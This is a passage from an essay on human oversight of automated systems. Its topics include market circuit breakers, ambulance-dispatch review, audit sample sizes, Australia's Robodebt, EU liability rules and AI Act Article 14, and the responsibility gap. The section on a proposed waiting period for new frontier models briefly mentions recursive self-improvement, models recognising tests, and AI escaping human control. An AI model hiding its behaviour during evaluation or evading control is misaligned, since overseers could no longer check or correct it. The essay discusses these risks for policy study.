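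People don't always use the time to calm down. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended it. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices down to the 7 per cent limit. Chinese shares were already under pressure, though, so it is hard to know how much the rule added to the fall.

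A trigger also responds only to the conditions its designers specified. A market-wide circuit breaker could not have helped Knight Capital in 2012, because the market as a whole barely moved. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, but the market-wide breaker never operated because the index didn't fall by the required 7 per cent.

The ambulance service could have the same problem. If it halted automatic dispatching whenever the average wait rose by 30 per cent, it would probably catch a broken traffic feed, but it wouldn't catch a system that made speakers of one dialect wait three minutes longer, because the citywide average would hardly change.

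Some deliberate delays are meant to reduce the reward for speed, not to give people time to think. The US stock exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This lets the exchange update its prices before a faster trader can take advantage of old ones, but no human could review an order in that time.

Other delays apply only to suspicious cases. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Most payments still go through at once, without waiting for the few that need a person's attention. An AI agent could work under a similar rule, waiting for approval only when people couldn't reverse its decision.

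### When waiting costs lives

Suppose the city held every ambulance until a supervisor had finished a four-minute review. In a case like that of the man who fell, sending the near ambulance instead of the distant one saves eight minutes. If every held dispatch offered the same possible saving and every minute counted equally, the policy would reduce total waiting time only if

share of dispatches corrected × 8 minutes > 4 minutes

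The supervisors would therefore have to correct more than half of all dispatches, and a city with such a bad dispatcher should replace it instead of reviewing its decisions. Reviewing each dispatch while the ambulance is moving would be much better. The caller loses no time if the dispatch was right, and a correction can still shorten the wait if it was wrong.

Waiting is even harder to justify for the most urgent calls. By a common estimate in emergency medicine, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 per cent with each minute that passes without resuscitation and defibrillation. Officials may also underestimate the harm of waiting, because a wrong dispatch leads to an inquiry but nobody investigates a death that happened because every ambulance left a minute later. Omission bias could also make deaths caused by waiting seem more acceptable.

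A pause makes more sense when the dispatcher proposes to close a call without sending anyone. The caller gains little from a quick refusal, and a mistaken one may be fatal. If the dispatcher keeps the call open and reserves a vehicle while a supervisor checks, the main drawback is that the vehicle is briefly unavailable to other callers.

### A waiting period for new models

Developers could also use delays to slow AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower gains in AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined possible legislation that included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period.

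The proposed waiting period is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. AI companies already use models for parts of this work. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and says they may soon be able to do so.

Unlike a circuit breaker, which has to detect danger first, this delay would apply even if a new model seemed perfectly safe. That is useful if the model can recognise tests. Somebody would still have to decide which models were capable enough to qualify, and evaluators would have to use the time well. Amodei also proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access, and the delay would give them time to examine a model before it influenced the next one.

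Anthropic has adopted a much shorter period of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that people can use extra time productively, though fixing a security flaw is a clearer task than judging a model's values.

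Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, six such waits would delay that point by only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the longer waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström wants developers to stop, even if their competitors don't. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

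*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve their own interests. He had made a similar complaint in September, when he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

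Amodei's company does have an interest in the rules, so it would be unwise to let developers decide which models qualify or choose their own evaluators. But the waiting period would mostly restrict companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, and could give their competitors time to catch up. Evaluators may still need the extra time, whoever benefits from it.

### Reviewing a sample

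Reviewers can work at their own speed after the event if the system has logged the data it had, what it did and when. Auditors use these logs to look for faults across many decisions. Nobody can properly review all 6,000 daily dispatches, so auditors have to decide how many to examine.

Suppose a fault affects a share p of decisions. If auditors choose n decisions at random, the chance that all n are free of the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, they need

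1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If a fault occurs in 0.1 per cent of decisions, a reviewer must check a random sample of at least 2,995 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a case. At four minutes each, these reviews take about 200 hours, or 25 working days for one person. In that time the system makes 150,000 decisions, of which about 150 have the fault.

The calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise the fault. If they recognise it only half the time, p effectively falls to 0.0005 and the number of reviews needed doubles. The last row of the table assumes that the fault occurs only when the system passes over the nearest ambulance, which it does in 5 per cent of dispatches. The fault then affects 2 per cent of those dispatches.

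| Decisions sampled | How often reviewers recognise the fault | Reviews needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dispatches | Always | 2,995 | about 200 hours |
| All dispatches | Half the time | 5,990 | about 400 hours |
| All dispatches | One time in ten | 29,956 | about 2,000 hours |
| Only those that pass over the nearest ambulance | Always | 149 | about 10 hours |

Checking the dispatches that are likely to contain faults therefore saves far more work than hiring extra reviewers. But auditors who checked only those would miss faults in ordinary dispatches, so they should still choose part of the sample at random.

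Auditors who review cases one at a time might never notice that speakers of one dialect wait longer, however many cases they review. To find this, they would have to compare waiting times between speakers of different dialects whose emergencies were equally serious.

### Appeal and compensation

An appeal lets the person affected start a review. The man who fell knows facts that the log may lack, such as how long he lay on the floor or whether he told the system about his blood thinners. But people appeal only if they know something went wrong, and he may never learn that a nearer ambulance was free.

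Winning an appeal also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes the system. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme claimed back welfare payments using a simple program that spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which they rightly received benefits.

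From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that this method could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge the rulings in a higher court. The tribunal could correct single decisions but had no power to stop the scheme, and its rulings were unpublished and bound nobody else, so the scheme continued until late 2019. Opacity doesn't explain the delay, because anyone could understand the program's arithmetic. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

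Compensation can't undo the wait of the man who fell, but it may help him, and the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new AI laws should add to existing liability instead of replacing it. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that followed those laws would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

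Such a lack of care is hard to prove because the company has most of the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, deals with part of this problem. It treats software as a product, and people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the defect is likely.

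### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Other articles require automatic logs and give people who are significantly harmed by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

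These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to emergency dispatch.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits AI agents. They argue that it assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters service and poses fairly stable risks afterwards. An agent that plans, uses tools and adapts to new situations fits neither assumption. They also think the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

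Ben Green makes a more basic criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and software companies shift blame onto the person overseeing the algorithm. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would be able to review that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

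The experiments on supervision give Green's criticism considerable support. A supervisor who has been told about automation bias still has only 4.8 seconds per dispatch, and she may not know when to press the stop button. However, Article 14 requires effective oversight, and regulators could interpret "effective" strictly, for example by requiring the city to plant faulty dispatches in a trial and report how many its supervisors caught. If regulators accept a training certificate and a stop button instead, Green's criticism will apply in full.

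### Meaningful human control

The same dispute about what counts as oversight recurs in international talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude arrangements in which a person is present but makes no real difference. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't control whom the weapon attacks.

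The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in 2018. They require a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. They also require that its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

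Under this definition, people can control a system without approving each action. Officials who chose the dispatcher's settings, understood their effects and checked that the dispatcher followed them could meet the definition, while a supervisor who clicks "approve" every 4.8 seconds could fall short. The definition therefore suits fast machines better than a rule that someone must approve every decision. But it also makes control harder to verify, because an inspector can count approvals more easily than she can establish that a system responds to the right reasons.

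States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference, later scheduled for November 2026. Recent drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among those against. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

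### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave its name to a problem with tracing harm by machines back to people. He argues that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as instructed. A machine that learns may behave in ways neither could have predicted. Blaming them would then be unfair, but blaming the machine wouldn't be appropriate either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

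One reply is that people can be responsible for using a machine they know to be unpredictable. Someone who keeps a tiger in the garden can't predict whom it will bite but is still to blame for keeping it. Daniel Tigard makes a broadly similar argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such technology. This reply is convincing if the city was reckless, but less so if officials tested the dispatcher thoroughly, had good evidence that it would save lives, and still could not have foreseen how it would treat the man who fell.

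The law can separate compensation from blame. If the dispatcher was defective, its maker may have to pay him even if nobody was careless. This closes the financial part of the gap, but he may also want somebody to explain the decision, admit that it was wrong and prevent it from happening again.

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. When two callers need the only free ambulance, one must wait, whatever the dispatcher decides, and a human dispatcher may blame herself for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that. But officials might also feel less responsible, and so have less reason to buy a second ambulance that would make the choice unnecessary.

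Before deployment, the city could also name an official who will answer for what the system does, including results that nobody predicted. She would explain its decisions, arrange compensation and correct the system, without having to pretend that she had made each decision herself. Officials already do something similar when they resign over departmental failures they did not personally cause.

The risk is that the city will give this job to someone with no power over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator in Tempe was clearly at fault, but the NTSB had also criticised Uber's decisions, and only she faced criminal charges. An official who answers for the ambulance dispatcher would need the authority to change its settings or take it out of service, and enough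 staff and time to find out when either is necessary.
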